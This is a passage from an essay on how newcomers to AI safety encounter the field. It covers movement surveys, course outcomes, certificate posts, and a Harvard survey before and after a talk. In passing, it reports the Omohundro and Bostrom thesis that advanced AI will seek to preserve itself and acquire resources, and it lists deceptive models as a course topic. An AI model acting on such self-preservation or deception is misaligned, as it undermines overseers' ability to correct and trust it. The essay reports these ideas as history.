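Effective altruists have answered a similar question in the movement's own surveys since 2014. That year, 39 per cent had first heard of effective altruism through LessWrong, but by 2024 under 10 per cent had. The most common sources in 2024 were personal contacts (18 per cent), 80,000 Hours (16 per cent), and books, articles and blog posts (13 per cent). Half of those who named a podcast had heard of the movement on Sam Harris's *Making Sense*, and only a handful mentioned press articles. These results depend on who publicises the survey. The share for 80,000 Hours falls to 11.5 per cent if the respondents it sent to the survey are excluded. The question is also about effective altruism rather than AI safety, and many people in the movement never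 work on AI.

There is therefore much better evidence that friends, student groups, books and a careers charity influence newcomers than that wikis and timelines do. If wikis and timelines have shaped what newcomers believe about the past, they have probably done so indirectly, for example through a student organiser who looked something up before a meeting. That is plausible, but nobody seems to have traced a case.

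### What they repeat

People who write about finishing a course mostly describe the field as it is now. A software engineer wrote in *Completing the BlueDot Technical AI Safety Course* that the course had given them a "working map" of research directions, threat models and evaluation methods, and that the interpretability unit had changed what they were working on. Another BlueDot Impact graduate, from 2025, listed the topics of data filtering, training methods, tests by outside organisations and models that deceive. In *BlueDot Technical AI Safety Course*, a short note with a certificate from February 2026, Baldwin valued the course's breadth but already knew many of the core ideas.

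These accounts are what one would expect from a course without a history lesson. The sample is also skewed, because people who post certificates are often looking for work, and employers are unlikely to ask about the field's history.

Better evidence of what readers use comes from people who compile resources themselves. Besides Luke Muehlhauser's chronology, the *Timeline of AI safety* cites several pages of the old LessWrong wiki. It cites one, "Basic AI drives", for its statement that Nick Bostrom took up and defended an idea from a 2008 paper by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, that almost any sufficiently advanced AI will try to preserve itself and acquire resources. It cites another for the debate between Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson about how suddenly AI might improve.

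In these cases, one can trace an account from page to page through its footnotes. But a handful of compilers don't represent newcomers in general, and they read wikis for a purpose that most students don't have.

### Why accounts resemble one another

If ten newcomers all say that Turing and Good had the first ideas, that Yudkowsky started an institute in 2000 and that Bostrom's book brought the subject to the public in 2014, they may have read the same page. They could also have worked out the order from the dates on the books, without ever seeing a timeline, because the events did happen in that order.

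Correct dates are nearly useless for detecting a common source. Scholars who trace how old manuscripts were copied from one another rely on shared mistakes, because two scribes are unlikely to make the same mistake independently. A student essay that called C. Maxwell Cade "Cecil Maxwell", for example, would almost certainly have taken the name from Timelines Wiki, directly or through another text.

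The same test can also provide evidence against copying, since neither Timelines Wiki nor Longterm Wiki repeats the LessWrong wiki's wrong year for Vernor Vinge's essay. Shared omissions, such as Turing's 1951 lecture, are harder to interpret. His 1950 paper is so much better known that several writers could have missed the lecture independently.

A few prominent authors could also produce the resemblance without wikis. In Coefficient Giving's survey, three times as many people named Yudkowsky's writing as named LessWrong, the site where much of it appears. The opening chapter of *Superintelligence* gives Bostrom's own version of the early history, so the book's readers might give much the same names even if no timelines existed.

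Selection also matters, because people who come to AI safety often agree with part of the story before they take a course. Max Nadeau, who makes grants for technical research at Coefficient Giving, decided in high school that human-level AI would arrive in his lifetime and that people needed to handle it well, but he didn't know anyone was working on this. Kaufman knew from an early age that a superintelligence would be frightening if someone built it, though he expected to be dead by then.

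Nadeau learned from the people he met at Harvard that others were working on the problem and that "they have a whole way of thinking about it". His case suggests that people arrive already concerned and learn the concepts from the community. They could easily pick up a history along with the concepts, but Nadeau doesn't mention one. Ahmed and colleagues found that the community's activities reinforce one another, which is compatible with all of these explanations.

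Accounts of the field's history also agree less than the phrase "standard narrative" suggests. Those by insiders and others begin anywhere from a seventeenth-century golem to Turing in 1950. Many share a break in 2000 and a small group of names, but the real order of events and the fame of a few authors could explain much of that overlap.

### Changed careers and changed minds

BlueDot Impact has followed its students' careers more closely than their opinions. It estimated that 18 of the 342 people on the 2022 alignment course were already working on AI safety when it accepted them. It later searched for the participants online and sent out a survey in January 2024, and concluded that 123 of them, a little over a third, were working on AI safety more or less full-time.

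*Best practices already exist*, an essay by the founder of the training programme ML4Good, gives a similar proportion, with about 150 of the programme's 400 or so alumni working in the field. The founder acknowledges this connection and tells readers to "discount accordingly".

Neither number shows how many would have changed careers anyway. People apply for such courses because they are thinking about the work, and there were many more jobs in AI safety in 2024 than in 2022. BlueDot turned away about a hundred applicants for the 2022 course. Following their careers in the same way would give a rough comparison, though BlueDot presumably rejected those it thought less promising.

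Taking a new job is also poor evidence that someone's beliefs have changed. In *Thread*, Clifford (2023) asked people who had taken AGI Safety Fundamentals what they had learned and whether it had affected their plans. One participant thought the course was well worth the time but had hoped for more arguments for and against AI being an existential risk. There were few, so the course "didn't change my mind much". The same person compared the benefit to studying an ecosystem with better glasses. A course can evidently help people follow a debate without changing their position on it.

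The closest thing to a proper test of persuasion comes from a single event. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) gave a Harvard audience the same survey before and after a talk, a two-sided conversation and a question session about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They matched the before and after answers of 89 people. After the event, the median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to human extinction or severe disempowerment was 70 per cent.

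Matching each person's answers is the right way to measure a change. But people who spend an evening on a book with that title are unlikely to be typical, and some may have answered more dramatically while the talk was fresh. Soares also co-wrote the book. And an evening with an author is very different from eight weeks of reading, so the result can't replace a study of a course.

Kestin and Soares asked about the size of the risk, how confident people were in their estimates, and how high a priority the problem should be. They didn't ask who first worried about AI, and had no reason to. No course organiser appears to have published answers to that question either, although it would be easy to ask. Organisers could put it on the application form and again in the final survey, and applicants who didn't get a place could answer it too. If most applicants named Yudkowsky and Bostrom before the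 first session, they would almost certainly have learned that answer outside the course.
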